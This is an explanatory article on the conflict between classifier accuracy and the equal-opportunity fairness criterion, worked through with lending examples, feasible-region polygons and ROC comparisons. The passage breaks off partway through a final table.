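# Equal Opportunity and Accuracy Under Realised Outcomes

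## What do accuracy, equal opportunity and realised outcomes mean?

Equal opportunity is a fairness criterion for classifiers, the rules that sort people into two classes using recorded facts about them. Banks use such rules to grant or refuse loans, and colleges use them to admit or reject applicants. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposed the criterion for cases where people belong to different groups, such as races or sexes, and one outcome is desirable. The classifier must accept the same share of each group's members who turn out well, such as borrowers who repay.

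Equal opportunity appealed to people partly because it seemed compatible with accuracy, since a classifier that predicts every outcome perfectly satisfies it. Real classifiers are rarely close to perfect, because the facts on an application form do not determine whether the applicant will repay. Pinzón, Palamidessi and colleagues (2021), in *On the impossibility of non-trivial accuracy under fairness constraints*, proved that under such uncertainty the most accurate classifier can violate equal opportunity. They also proved that for some populations no classifier that satisfies equal opportunity is more accurate than giving everyone the same answer. A peer-reviewed conference version, *On the Impossibility of Non-trivial Accuracy in Presence of Fairness Constraints*, followed in 2022, and an extended journal version, *On the Incompatibility of Accuracy and Equal Opportunity*, in 2024.

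### A lender and two groups of applicants

Suppose a lender accepts or refuses each applicant, knowing some features, such as income and credit history, and which of two groups, 0 or 1, the applicant belongs to. The outcome Y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if the applicant defaults. Accepting someone amounts to predicting Y = 1. Here the positive outcome is always the good one, but people who model credit risk often call default the "positive" outcome, which swaps the meaning of half the terms below. The textbook chapter *Classification*, by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, lists this as a frequent source of confusion.

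Each applicant has a success probability q, the chance that Y is 1 given the applicant's features and group. If 70 of every 100 applicants with the same features and group repay, then q is 0.7 for all 100. The data source is the joint distribution of features, group and outcome. The frequency of each combination of features and group, together with its value of q, fully determines this distribution. A data source is deterministic if every q is 0 or 1, so that features and group determine the outcome, and probabilistic otherwise.

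Pinzón and colleagues give several reasons why q would lie strictly between 0 and 1. The recorded features may hold too little information or contain errors. Circumstances can also force different outcomes on identical inputs, as when two equally qualified candidates apply for a single job. These reasons can apply even if the world is not random. A value of 0.7 reflects the uncertainty that remains given a particular set of features, and a lender who recorded more about the same 100 people might be able to tell some of the 70 from some of the 30.

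The set-up makes two idealising assumptions. The first is that the classifier's answer has no effect on Y. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan point out that this is often false in practice. For example, a school that predicts a student will drop out may step in and prevent it. In lending, a refused applicant never gets a loan to repay, so Y has to mean what would have happened if the loan had been made. The second assumption is that the lender knows every q exactly, whereas real lenders estimate q from past cases and make mistakes. This assumption favours the lender, so any conflict that remains under it cannot be caused by poor estimation.

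A classifier assigns an acceptance probability, h, to each combination of features and group. Many classifiers use only h = 0 and h = 1. A randomised classifier may also use values in between, for example by accepting two thirds of the applicants with a given combination by lottery. Pinzón and colleagues note that chance is sometimes the only fair way to allocate something scarce and indivisible. Equal opportunity sometimes requires lotteries too, as a later example shows.

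### Accuracy and the cut-off of one half

Accuracy is the probability that the classifier's answer matches the outcome. The error is one minus the accuracy. Consider applicants with success probability q whom the lender accepts with probability h. The lender can go wrong by accepting someone who defaults, which has probability h(1 − q), or by refusing someone who would have repaid, which has probability (1 − h)q. Adding the two gives

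error = h(1 − q) + (1 − h)q = q + h(1 − 2q).

If q is above one half, 1 − 2q is negative, so every increase in h lowers the error and the lender should accept all these applicants. If q is below one half, the lender should refuse them all. At exactly one half, the choice does not affect the error. The classifier's overall error is the average of these errors over all applicants. Since the lender can set h separately for each combination of features and group, minimising the error for each combination also minimises the overall error. The result is the Bayes classifier, which accepts exactly the applicants with q above one half. No other classifier, randomised or not, is more accurate. For example, accepting applicants with q = 0.7 seven times in ten, to match their repayment rate, raises the error on them from 30% to 42%.

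The cut-off is one half only because accuracy weighs both mistakes equally. If accepting a defaulter costs c times as much as refusing a repayer, the same calculation gives a cut-off of c/(1 + c). In a case study of US credit scores, Hardt and colleagues consider a lender for whom c is 82/18. This lender should accept only people with at least an 82% chance of not defaulting.

The two constant rules, which give everyone the same answer, are at the other extreme from the Bayes classifier. The rule that accepts everyone is right whenever the applicant repays, so its accuracy is P(Y=1), the share of all applicants who repay. The rule that refuses everyone has accuracy P(Y=0). The larger of these two numbers is the trivial accuracy. A lender can reach it without reading any forms, though it may be high. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan give the example of a rule that always predicts no fatal traffic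 accident in the coming year, which is nearly always right but useless for assessing anyone's risk.

Both benchmarks have a compact formula. On applicants with success probability q, the Bayes classifier is right with probability q or 1 − q, whichever is larger, and that equals 1/2 + |q − 1/2|. Writing E for the average over all applicants, Pinzón and colleagues obtain

Bayes accuracy = 1/2 + E|q − 1/2|, and trivial accuracy = 1/2 + |E[q] − 1/2|.

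The difference between the two is the most accuracy a lender can gain by using the features and group membership. Requiring equal opportunity can lower accuracy by at most that difference, because a lender can always satisfy the requirement with a constant rule, as the next definitions show.

### Equal opportunity

The true positive rate (TPR) of a classifier in a group is the share of that group's repayers whom the classifier accepts, or P(accept | Y = 1, group). Hardt and colleagues say that a classifier satisfies equal opportunity when this rate is the same in both groups, so that repayers in each group have had the same chance of getting a loan. The opportunity gap, which is the TPR of group 1 minus that of group 0, measures departures from this rule. A gap of 0.1 means that the lender accepts ten more out of every hundred repayers in group 1 than in group 0.

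They proposed the criterion as an alternative to demographic parity, which requires the lender to accept the same share of applicants in each group. They saw two problems with demographic parity. First, a lender can comply with it by choosing carefully in one group and accepting unqualified people at the same rate in the other. Second, if repayment rates differ between the groups, a lender that accepts exactly the people who will repay violates demographic parity, though they thought this could hardly count as discrimination. Comparing only repayers removes the second problem and much of the first.

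Equal opportunity places no condition on people who default. A lender could accept 80% of the repayers in both groups, but 10% of the defaulters in one group and 60% in the other, and the opportunity gap would still be zero. Accepting a defaulter is a false positive, and Hardt and colleagues have a stricter criterion, equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates. They present equal opportunity as a deliberate relaxation of equalized odds that usually leaves the lender with more useful predictions. Whether ignoring defaulters is harmless depends on the setting, since a loan that the borrower cannot repay may hurt the borrower as well as the bank.

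Equal opportunity also doesn't specify how the classifier should reach its decisions. Hardt and colleagues call the criterion "oblivious" because checking it requires only the joint statistics of outcome, decision and group, not which features the classifier uses or why. They therefore say that the criterion cannot prove a classifier fair or unfair, and offer it as a way to find and measure possible problems that need closer study.

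Both constant rules satisfy equal opportunity. Accepting everyone gives both groups a true positive rate of 1, because every repayer is accepted, and refusing everyone gives both a rate of 0. A lottery that ignores the forms and accepts each applicant with probability 0.3 also satisfies it, with a rate of 0.3 in both groups. A lender can therefore always satisfy equal opportunity, but how much accuracy it can keep while doing so depends on the data source.

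### Counting people by what happened

The true positive rate includes only applicants whose realised outcome, meaning what actually happened to them, was repayment. Suppose two applicants hand in identical forms and both have q = 0.4. One repays, and the other loses a job and defaults. Only the first is included, although the lender could not have told them apart. Similarly, an applicant with q = 0.95 who defaults is excluded, while one with q = 0.05 who repays counts as much as anyone else who repays.

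Like equal opportunity, many proposed fairness criteria relate predictions to actual outcomes, as Hedden observes in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). For predictions about the future, however, it is less clear what a correct answer for one person would be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* gives the example of a tool that labels people likely to reoffend. If 70% of the people with that label reoffend, the tool may be accurate even though a particular person with the label never does. Whether realised outcomes are the right basis for judging fairness is disputed.

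Although realised outcomes define the true positive rate, a lender who knows every q can calculate it before any loan falls due. By the definition of conditional probability, the true positive rate in a group is the probability that a member of the group both repays and gets accepted, divided by the probability that a member repays. The denominator is the group's average success probability, E[q]. For the numerator, look at group members with the same features. A share q of them will repay, and the lender accepts each with probability h. The lender has only the form to go on, plus perhaps a lottery unconnected with the outcome, so among people with the same form acceptance is independent of repayment. The probability of both is h times q. Averaging over the group gives the identity that Pinzón and colleagues use throughout:

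TPR = E[h × q] / E[q], with both averages taken within the group.

The true positive rate is undefined unless the group contains some people who repay. On this reading, it is an average of acceptance probabilities, weighted by each person's probability of repaying, q. Someone with q = 0.8 counts twice as much as someone with q = 0.4, and everyone with any chance of repaying has some weight. Refusing people who are unlikely to repay therefore still lowers the true positive rate, and lowers it more in a group with many such people.

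Suppose ten people represent ten equal slices of a large group 0, five with q = 0.8 and five with q = 0.4. The Bayes classifier accepts the first five and refuses the rest. Four of the first five repay and two of the other five would, so the classifier accepts four of the six repayers, a true positive rate of two thirds. The identity gives the same rate, since E[h × q] is (5 × 0.8)/10 = 0.4, E[q] is (4 + 2)/10 = 0.6, and 0.4/0.6 is two thirds. The classifier is right about four of the people it accepts and three of those it refuses, so its accuracy within this group is 0.7, against 0.6 for accepting everyone. The number of repayers would vary between batches of ten actual borrowers, but the identity applies to the population they come from.

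Group 1 has the same two sorts of people in different proportions, eight with q = 0.8 and two with q = 0.4. The same classifier has a true positive rate of 6.4/7.2 = 8/9 in group 1, so the opportunity gap is 2/9, about 0.22. A lender who never randomises can produce only four true positive rates in each group: 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 in group 0, and 0, 1/9, 8/9 and 1 in group 1. The groups' rates match only at 0 and at 1, which are the constant rules of rejecting everyone and accepting everyone. Randomising allows other matches. If the lender also accepts group 0's weaker applicants with probability 2/3, the rate in group 0 becomes (4 + 4/3)/6 = 8/9, and the gap closes.

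### How this differs from the impossibility theorems

Readers probably know a different kind of impossibility result about fair algorithms, which proves that several measures of fairness cannot hold together. That research grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, considered three conditions: that a score of, say, 0.6 means a 60% chance of the positive outcome in each group, that people with the positive outcome receive the same average score in each group, and that people with the negative outcome do too. All three can hold only if prediction is perfect or the groups have equal base rates, where the base rate is the share of a group with Y = 1. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved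 a related result for yes-or-no labels. If the people labelled high-risk reoffend at the same rate in each group, and base rates differ (in the COMPAS data they were 51% for black and 39% for white defendants), then the groups cannot have both equal false positive rates and equal false negative rates. More recently, *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds* (2026) relates the conflict between those two measures to the imbalance in base rates. Pinzón and colleagues study the conflict between accuracy and a single fairness measure, equal opportunity. This is a different problem, because the conflict can remain even when base rates are equal. Suppose everyone in one group has q = 0.6, while in the other group half the people have q = 1 and half have q = 0.2. Both base rates are 0.6, yet the Bayes classifier accepts every repayer in the first group and only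 five sixths of them in the second.

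## Which combinations of accuracy and opportunity gap can a classifier reach?

A lender can describe each classifier by two numbers, its error and its opportunity gap. The feasible region is the set of all such pairs that classifiers can attain on a given data source. Pinzón and colleagues proved that this region is a convex polygon when applicants fall into finitely many types, where a type is a combination of features and group. They also proved that each corner is attained by a deterministic classifier, meaning one that makes no random decisions, and that the region is unchanged by a half turn about the point with error 1/2 and gap 0.

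### Four types of applicant

The loan example has 1,000 applicants of four types, with 500 applicants in each group. Each type's name in the table combines the group number with the applicants' standing within that group.

| Type | Applicants | q | Repayers | Change in error if accepted | Change in gap if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0-low | 300 | 0.2 | 60 | +0.18 | −0.333 |
| 0-high | 200 | 0.6 | 120 | −0.04 | −0.667 |
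| 1-low | 100 | 0.4 | 40 | +0.02 | +0.111 |
| 1-high | 400 | 0.8 | 320 | −0.24 | +0.889 |

The last two columns show changes relative to refusing everyone. That rule has an error of 0.54, because 540 of the 1,000 applicants would have repaid, and a gap of 0. If the lender instead accepts the 400 applicants of type 1-high, it corrects 320 mistakes and makes 80 new ones, so the error falls by 240 in 1,000, or 0.24. It also accepts 320 of the 360 repayers in group 1, which raises both that group's true positive rate and the gap by 0.889. Accepting people in group 0 lowers the gap.

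### Why error and gap are linear

A classifier for these applicants is a list of four acceptance probabilities, one per type, each between 0 and 1. The possible lists fill a four-dimensional box, just as they would fill a square with two types or a cube with three. The box's 16 corners are the classifiers that accept or refuse each type outright. Every other point is a classifier that uses a lottery for at least one type.

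To go from the box to the error and gap, write p for the share of all applicants who belong to a type. Averaging the error formula for a single type over the whole population gives

error = P(Y=1) + the sum over all types of p(1 − 2q)h.

The identity for the true positive rate gives

gap = (sum of pqh over types in group 1) / P(Y=1, group 1) − (sum of pqh over types in group 0) / P(Y=1, group 0).

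The error and the opportunity gap are both linear in the acceptance probabilities h, apart from the constant P(Y=1) in the error. The gap is a difference of two ratios, but it is linear because their denominators count the people who repay, and the lender's decisions do not change that number. If the fairness measure were instead the share of accepted applicants who repay, the denominator would depend on h, and the argument would fail.

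Linearity means that accepting a type has the same effect whatever the lender does with the other types. In the loan example, accepting type 1-high moves the classifier 0.24 to the left and 0.889 up on a plot of gap against error. Accepting half of that type by lottery moves it half as far in the same direction. Each type's effect can therefore be drawn as a fixed arrow, and a classifier's position is the starting point (0.54, 0) plus each arrow scaled by the fraction of that type accepted.

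### Convexity, corners and symmetry

A region is convex if it contains the whole straight line between any two of its points. If the lender tosses a weighted coin to choose between two classifiers, each type's acceptance probability is a weighted average of its probabilities under the two. The error and the gap are linear in these probabilities, so they are averaged with the same weights, and the new classifier lies on the line between the original two. Changing the coin's weight gives every point on that line.

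The region is also a polygon. Any classifier can be applied by drawing one random number between 0 and 1, then accepting every type whose h is above that number and refusing the rest. A type with h = 0.7 then has a 70% chance of acceptance, as it should, and each draw gives a deterministic classifier. Every classifier is therefore a mixture of deterministic ones, and every point in the region is a weighted average of their points. With n types there are only 2ⁿ deterministic classifiers, and the weighted averages of finitely many points in a plane form a convex polygon. Pinzón and colleagues get the same result from a general theorem that maps of this kind, which are linear up to a constant, turn a box into a polygon or another flat-sided shape.

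Suppose next that a classifier uses a lottery for some type, so that h for that type is strictly between 0 and 1. Changing h always moves the classifier's point, because it leaves the error unchanged only if q = 1/2 and the gap unchanged only if q = 0. Raising h slightly and lowering it by the same amount move the point equal distances in opposite directions, so the original point is the midpoint of a line segment in the region and cannot be a corner. Only deterministic classifiers can therefore be corners.

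The symmetry comes from reversing every decision, which replaces each h with 1 − h. The reversed classifier is right exactly when the original is wrong, so its error is one minus the original error. Each group's true positive rate becomes one minus what it was, which changes the sign of the gap. Reversing a classifier at (0.26, 0.222) therefore gives one at (0.74, −0.222).

The polygon collapses to a line segment when everyone within each group has the same q and half of all applicants repay. For example, if the two groups are the same size, with q = 0.4 throughout group 0 and q = 0.6 throughout group 1, the region is the segment from (0.4, 1) to (0.6, −1). This is a counterexample to the statement by Pinzón and colleagues that the collapse happens only if every applicant has q = 1/2.

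### The polygon of the loan example

Starting at the bottom of the region is a quicker way to find the corners than plotting all 16 deterministic classifiers and discarding those inside the outline. The classifier at the bottom accepts everyone in group 0 and nobody in group 1, so its gap is −1, the lowest possible. From there, the lender can raise the gap with four moves: stop accepting 0-low, stop accepting 0-high, start accepting 1-low, or start accepting 1-high. Every classifier results from making some fraction of each move.

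Per unit of gap, dropping 0-low lowers the error by 0.54 and adding 1-high lowers it by 0.27, while dropping 0-high raises it by 0.06 and adding 1-low raises it by 0.18. The lender reaches any gap with the least error by making the moves in this order. This traces the left side of the polygon from bottom to top, and the half turn gives the right side.

| Types accepted | Error | Gap |
|---|---|---|
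| 0-low, 0-high | 0.68 | −1 |
| 0-high | 0.50 | −0.667 |
| 0-high, 1-high (Bayes classifier) | 0.26 | 0.222 |
| 1-high | 0.30 | 0.889 |
| 1-low, 1-high | 0.32 | 1 |
| 0-low, 1-low, 1-high | 0.50 | 0.667 |
| 0-low, 1-low | 0.74 | −0.222 |
| 0-low, 0-high, 1-low | 0.70 | −0.889 |

Each step down the table, and the step from the last row back to the first, changes the decision for one type. Each type accounts for two parallel sides of the polygon, one where the lender starts accepting that type and one where the lender stops. So n types give at most 2n corners, although there are 2ⁿ deterministic classifiers. With ten types, there would be 1,024 deterministic classifiers but at most 20 corners.

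The other eight deterministic classifiers in the loan example lie inside the polygon. They include both constant rules, with the rule that refuses everyone at (0.54, 0) and the rule that accepts everyone at (0.46, 0).

### How to read the plot

Pinzón and colleagues plot error on the horizontal axis and the gap on the vertical axis, so accuracy increases towards the left. Classifiers that satisfy equal opportunity are on the horizontal line where the gap is 0, and those that favour repayers in group 1 are above it.

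For every data source, the region spans gaps from −1 to 1, because a lender can accept everyone in one group and nobody in the other. The Bayes classifier is always its leftmost point, unless some applicants have q exactly 1/2, in which case the region has a left side that includes the Bayes classifier. By symmetry, the error ranges from the Bayes error to one minus the Bayes error, which is 0.26 to 0.74 in the loan example. With a deterministic source, the Bayes classifier is at (0, 0). Pinzón and colleagues plot a source with success probabilities of about 0.89, 0.90, 0.13 and 0.21, whose outcomes are less uncertain than those in the loan example. From their figures, its Bayes classifier has an error of about 0.13 and a gap of about −0.07.

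In the loan example, the line at gap 0 crosses the polygon between errors of 0.32 and 0.68. The most accurate classifier with zero gap is therefore at (0.32, 0), on the side between the corners (0.50, −0.667) and (0.26, 0.222). Along this side, the lender accepts all of 0-high, refuses both low types, and accepts some fraction of 1-high. Accepting three quarters of 1-high closes the gap, because the lender then accepts two thirds of the repayers in each group (120 of 180 in group 0 and 240 of 360 in group 1). This classifier's accuracy of 0.68 is well above the trivial accuracy of 0.54 but below the Bayes accuracy of 0.74, because closing the gap means refusing some applicants who would probably repay.

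Classifiers with the same accuracy can have very different gaps. Along the vertical line at an error of 0.32, the polygon extends from a gap of 0 to a gap of 1. The classifier just described has a gap of 0, and the one that accepts everyone in group 1 and refuses everyone in group 0 has a gap of 1. Both classify 68% of applicants correctly.

The frontier, where error cannot fall without widening the gap, is the part of the polygon's edge from (0.32, 0) to the Bayes classifier at (0.26, 0.222). A lender who wants a low error and a small gap can ignore the rest of the edge. For instance, error and gap both increase along the side from the Bayes classifier to (0.30, 0.889). If the lender will tolerate a gap of up to 0.1, the best choice is the classifier on the frontier with a gap of 0.1, which accepts 345 of the 400 applicants in 1-high and has an error of 0.293.

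### What lotteries add

As in the smaller example earlier, only the constant rules have zero gap if the lender never uses a lottery. With lotteries, the lender can also reach the rest of the polygon, including its sides, where the best classifier with zero gap lies.

A lender can run this lottery in two ways. It could draw separately for each applicant in 1-high, accepting each with probability 3/4, or make a single draw for the whole batch, accepting all 400 with probability 3/4 and none of them otherwise. Both procedures have the same expected error, and both have a gap of zero because the definition averages over the lottery. In any one batch, however, separate draws give a gap close to zero when there are many applicants, while the single draw gives a gap of either 0.222 or −0.667. Applicants would surely care which procedure the lender used, but both correspond to the same point in the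 region.

Pinzón and colleagues defend the use of chance by pointing to public lotteries such as the US Diversity Visa programme and Beijing's draw for car licence plates. The analogy is only partial, because those programmes ration something scarce, whereas the lender in the example has enough money for all 400 applicants and refuses 100 of them to equalise a rate.

Lotteries matter less when success probabilities vary smoothly. In the loan example, the polygon has a long flat side because 400 people share the same group and the same q. If their success probabilities were spread out, the lender could accept those most likely to succeed, down to a cutoff, without a lottery. The flat sides would shrink as the types became smaller and more numerous, and in the limit the polygon's boundary would become a smooth curve. Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026), in *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic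 Frontiers with Selective Labels*, prove a similar result for a three-dimensional region whose coordinates are the two groups' average losses and the difference between the groups on a chosen fairness measure. They assume, roughly, that no sizeable share of people is close to a tie between acceptance and refusal. The region's boundary then has no flat parts, and any classifier that uses a lottery for a positive share of people falls inside the boundary.

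### The cut-offs behind the frontier

The order of the moves along the polygon's left side depends on how much the error changes per unit of gap. For a type in a given group, this change is P(Y=1, group) × (2 − 1/q), with a sign that depends on the group and on whether the lender is adding or dropping the type. The number of applicants in the type cancels out. The lender therefore adds people in group 1 from the highest q to the lowest and drops people in group 0 from the lowest q to the highest, so each group has its own cut-off at every point on the left side.

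Sharma, Koç and colleagues (2026), in *Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels*, give a formula for these cut-offs. Let λ be the increase in error that the lender will accept to lower the gap by one unit. Minimising error + λ × gap, one type at a time, gives

cut-off in group 1 = 1 / (2 − λ/P(Y=1, group 1)), and cut-off in group 0 = 1 / (2 + λ/P(Y=1, group 0)).

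When λ is 0, both cut-offs are one half, as for the Bayes classifier. In the loan example, P(Y=1, group 1) is 0.36 and P(Y=1, group 0) is 0.18. Along the frontier, λ is 0.27, the rate at which error and gap trade off on that side. The formula gives a cut-off of 0.8 in group 1 and about 0.29 in group 0. Applicants in 1-high have q = 0.8, which equals their group's cut-off, so the lender can accept any fraction of them and stay on the frontier. Sharma and colleagues avoid such ties by assuming that q has a continuous distribution in each group. Their method also covers gaps in acceptance rates, which are linear in h too.

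### Comparison with ROC curves

Hardt and colleagues had already plotted equal opportunity on different axes, with the false positive rate (the share of defaulters whom the lender accepts) on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. As the lender lowers its cut-off for one group, both rates rise from 0 to 1 and trace that group's receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. Lotteries can reach the points beneath the curve. A classifier appears as two points, one for each group, and satisfies equal opportunity if they are at the same height.

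In the loan example, group 0's curve runs from (0, 0) through (0.25, 0.667) to (1, 1), and group 1's from (0, 0) through (0.571, 0.889) to (1, 1). The middle points belong to the Bayes classifier, and the difference in their heights is its gap of 0.222. A classifier with zero gap has the same height on both curves, so the best one is at the height where the two groups' combined mistakes are fewest. Per 1,000 applicants, there are 540 mistakes at height 0, 320 at 2/3, 380 at 8/9 and 460 at 1. The total changes linearly between these heights, so the minimum is at 2/3, which is the same classifier that the polygon gives.

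Hardt and colleagues showed that this search is always easy, because the lowest achievable cost in each group is a convex function of the true positive rate. The sum over groups is therefore also convex, and a simple numerical search finds its minimum. They designed the method to correct an existing score without retraining the model or using the applicants' features. In principle, this restriction could leave the lender with worse options than the feasible region, which allows any use of the features. If the score is q itself, however, they proved that some optimal classifier with equal opportunity needs only the score and the group.

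The ROC plot does not show overall error directly, because calculating it also requires the number of repayers and defaulters in each group. Pinzón and colleagues describe their own plot, which has overall error and the opportunity gap on its axes, as complementary. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and colleagues, 2021) uses a third plot, with one group's error rate on each axis.

Plotting error and gap also hides some differences between classifiers. The lender could toss a fair coin for every applicant, which gives an error of 0.50 and a gap of 0. Accepting 25% of 0-high, 30% of 1-low, 15% of 1-high and nobody in 0-low gives the same error and gap, but only one in six repayers gets a loan, compared with half under the coin toss. The polygon also doesn't show how many defaulters are accepted in each group. At the best point with zero gap, the lender accepts 25% of defaulters in group 0 and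 43% of those in group 1. The ROC plot shows this difference as the horizontal distance between two points at the same height.

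## When does equal opportunity cost accuracy, and how much?

Equal opportunity doesn't reduce accuracy if some classifier with the highest possible accuracy also has a gap of zero. If no applicant has q exactly 1/2, only the Bayes classifier has that accuracy, so the lender loses accuracy exactly when the share of repayers with q above 1/2 differs between groups.

### When the Bayes classifier already has no gap

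Deterministic sources always meet this condition, because their Bayes classifier makes no mistakes and both true positive rates are 1.

Some probabilistic sources meet it too. If every applicant in both groups has q above one half, the Bayes classifier accepts everyone and the gap is zero. Equal opportunity then doesn't reduce accuracy, but only because using the features can't improve accuracy over accepting everyone.

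The condition can also hold by coincidence. Suppose half of group 0 has q = 0.8 and half has q = 0.4, while half of group 1 has q = 0.6 and half has q = 0.3. The Bayes classifier accepts the stronger half of each group, which contains two thirds of that group's repayers (0.8 out of 1.2 in group 0, and 0.6 out of 0.9 in group 1). The gap is zero even though the base rates are 0.6 and 0.45. But a lender who worries more about defaults and uses a cut-off of 0.7 would still accept two thirds of the repayers in group 0 and nobody in group 1.

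Accepting or refusing applicants with q exactly 1/2 has no effect on accuracy. Menon and Williamson (2017), in *The cost of fairness in classification*, point out that the most accurate classifiers can therefore differ in fairness. If enough of these applicants are in the right group, the lender can use them to close a gap without losing accuracy.

### How chance opens a gap

Now suppose that everyone in group 0 has q = 0.4 and everyone in group 1 has q = 0.6. The Bayes classifier refuses everyone in group 0, including the 40% who would have repaid, and accepts everyone in group 1, so the gap is 1, the largest possible. Pinzón and colleagues proved this for a family of sources in which q is one half minus some amount in group 0 and one half plus the same amount in group 1. The amount can vary with the features.

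Replacing the Bayes classifier's all-or-nothing decisions with probabilistic ones doesn't remove the gap in true positive rates. If the lender accepts each applicant with probability q, the rates are 0.4 and 0.6, a gap of 0.2. With groups of equal size, this also lowers accuracy from 0.6 to 0.52.

The size of the gap says little about the cost of closing it. Take two groups of equal size, with q = 0.499 in one and q = 0.501 in the other. The gap is still 1, but the Bayes classifier's accuracy is only 0.501. Every classifier with zero gap has an accuracy of 0.5 here, so equal opportunity costs 0.001. With q = 0.1 and q = 0.9 the gap is again 1, but closing it costs 0.4. (In both cases the lender ends up no better off than with a constant rule, which is the subject of the next section.)

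Pinzón and colleagues suggest that the conflict in their examples may come from the disparity between the groups already in the data. The groups must differ in some way for the conflict to arise, but their base rates can be the same. In the earlier example, both groups had a base rate of 0.6, but the Bayes classifier still had a gap of one sixth because q was more spread out in one group than in the other.

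### Sources with no conflict at any cut-off

Sharma, Bhattacharyya and colleagues (2025), in *On Optimal Steering to Achieve Exact Fairness*, call a data source ideal if the best classifier satisfies equal opportunity however the two kinds of mistake are weighted. This is a stronger kind of compatibility because the groups must have equal shares of their repayers above every possible cut-off, not just above one half.

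Matching the shares at every cut-off is a demanding condition, because it requires q to have the same distribution among the repayers of both groups. For each repayer with success probability q there are on average 1/q applicants with that q, so five applicants if q is 0.2. The groups must therefore have the same number of applicants per repayer at every level of q above 0. If we leave out applicants with q = 0, the groups must then have the same base rate and the same distribution of q among all their applicants. The number of applicants with q = 0 can differ between the groups, because none of them repay and so they don't affect the true positive rate. This is why a deterministic source, where every q is 0 or 1, can be free of conflict when base rates differ.

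Sharma and colleagues derive exact conditions for a single feature, such as a credit score, that follows a normal distribution among the repayers of each group and another among the defaulters. They prove that the source is ideal if and only if the two groups have the same

- base rate,
- distance between the average scores of repayers and defaulters, measured in standard deviations of the repayers' scores, and
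- ratio between the standard deviations of the repayers' and defaulters' scores.

Strictly, the distance should be an absolute value. If high scores meant default in one group and repayment in the other, a lender who knew each applicant's group could reverse the scores for the first group.

A source can be ideal even when scores differ between groups. Suppose half of each group repays. In group 1, repayers average 700 and defaulters 650. In group 0, they average 640 and 590. All four standard deviations are 50 points. This source is ideal even though group 0 averages 60 points lower. The Bayes classifier accepts scores above 675 in group 1 and above 615 in group 0, and its true positive rate is 0.69 in both. The next table shows what happens when one of the three conditions fails.

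| Change to the matched groups | TPR in group 0 | TPR in group 1 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Group 1's base rate is 0.6 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| All scores in group 0 have a standard deviation of 100 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.09 |
| Only defaulters' scores in group 0 have a standard deviation of 100 | 0.85 | 0.69 | −0.16 |

In the third row, the base rates are equal and the average scores are unchanged, but the score predicts repayment less reliably in group 0. This could easily happen if people in that group had shorter credit histories.

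Real populations will rarely satisfy all three equalities exactly, and the first already fails in much of the data that people argue about, including COMPAS. For plain accuracy, which uses a single cut-off of one half, Sharma and colleagues note that their conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. The example with q = 0.8, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.3 shows the same for a source without normal features. But a lender would be unwise to count on such a coincidence, since a small change in the population or the cost of a default would undo it.

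When a source is ideal, demographic parity and equalized odds can also be met without any loss of accuracy, because both groups have the same distribution of q and a single cut-off affects them in the same way. Sharma and colleagues use this to edit data, searching for the ideal distribution closest to the original. The search is easiest when the base rates already match and they change only the disadvantaged group's features. In one experiment, they adjusted a language model's internal representations of short biographies, from which a classifier predicted each person's occupation. The differences in true positive rate between men and women shrank for every occupation. Accuracy stayed between 0.77 and 0.79, about the same as with other methods of adjustment.

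This doesn't mean that a lender can remove the trade-off by changing the data. If the lender rescales the features reversibly, each applicant's q stays the same, and so does the feasible region. A smaller gap at the same accuracy then suggests that the original classifier was not on the frontier. If the lender instead trains on an altered population, the "no trade-off" guarantee applies to that population, not to the actual applicants.

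### The price of moving a group's rate

When the Bayes classifier's true positive rates differ between groups, the lender can close the gap by lowering the higher rate, raising the lower one, or doing both. How much accuracy this loses depends on which applicants' decisions change.

Suppose the lender lowers a group's rate by refusing people with some q above one half. It has to refuse 1/q people on average to turn away one repayer. Refusing the repayer is a new mistake, but refusing the other 1/q − 1 people, who would have defaulted, corrects mistakes. The net increase is 2 − 1/q mistakes per repayer refused. To raise a group's rate, the lender accepts people with some q below one half. Accepting 1/q of them gains one repayer on average, which corrects one mistake, and adds 1/q − 1 defaulters, who are new mistakes. The net increase is 1/q − 2 mistakes per repayer gained.

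| q of the people affected | New decision | Net mistakes per repayer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | refuse | 0.89 |
| 0.8 | refuse | 0.75 |
| 0.6 | refuse | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | either | 0 |
| 0.4 | accept | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | accept | 3 |
| 0.1 | accept | 8 |

To convert this into accuracy per unit of true positive rate, write p₁ for P(Y=1, group 1), the share of all applicants who are in group 1 and repay, and p₀ for the same share in group 0. Moving a group's rate by a full unit means changing the decision for all its repayers, which gives the exchange rate from the previous section:

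accuracy lost per unit of TPR in group a = pₐ × |2 − 1/q|.

Accepting or refusing people whose chance of repaying is near one half makes little difference to accuracy. Further from one half, refusing a repayer still adds at most one net mistake, but accepting one can add any number if repayers are rare enough among the people the lender has to accept.

This gives a simple upper limit on the accuracy lost to equal opportunity. The lender can always close the gap by lowering the higher rate, which reduces accuracy by at most pₐ per unit, where a is the group with the higher rate. The total loss is therefore at most pₐ times the Bayes classifier's gap. In the loan example, the limit is 0.36 × 0.222 = 0.08.

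### Two routes in the loan example

In the loan example, the Bayes classifier's gap of 0.222 favours group 1. The lender can lower group 1's rate by refusing some of 1-high, who have q = 0.8. This reduces accuracy by 0.36 × 0.75 = 0.27 per unit of gap closed, so closing the whole gap lowers it by 0.06. The lender can instead raise group 0's rate by accepting some of 0-low, who have q = 0.2. This reduces accuracy by 0.18 × 3 = 0.54 per unit, or 0.12 for the whole gap.

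| | Bayes classifier | Lower group 1's rate | Raise group 0's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in decisions | none | refuse 100 of 1-high | accept 200 of 0-low |
| TPR in group 0 | 0.667 | 0.667 | 0.889 |
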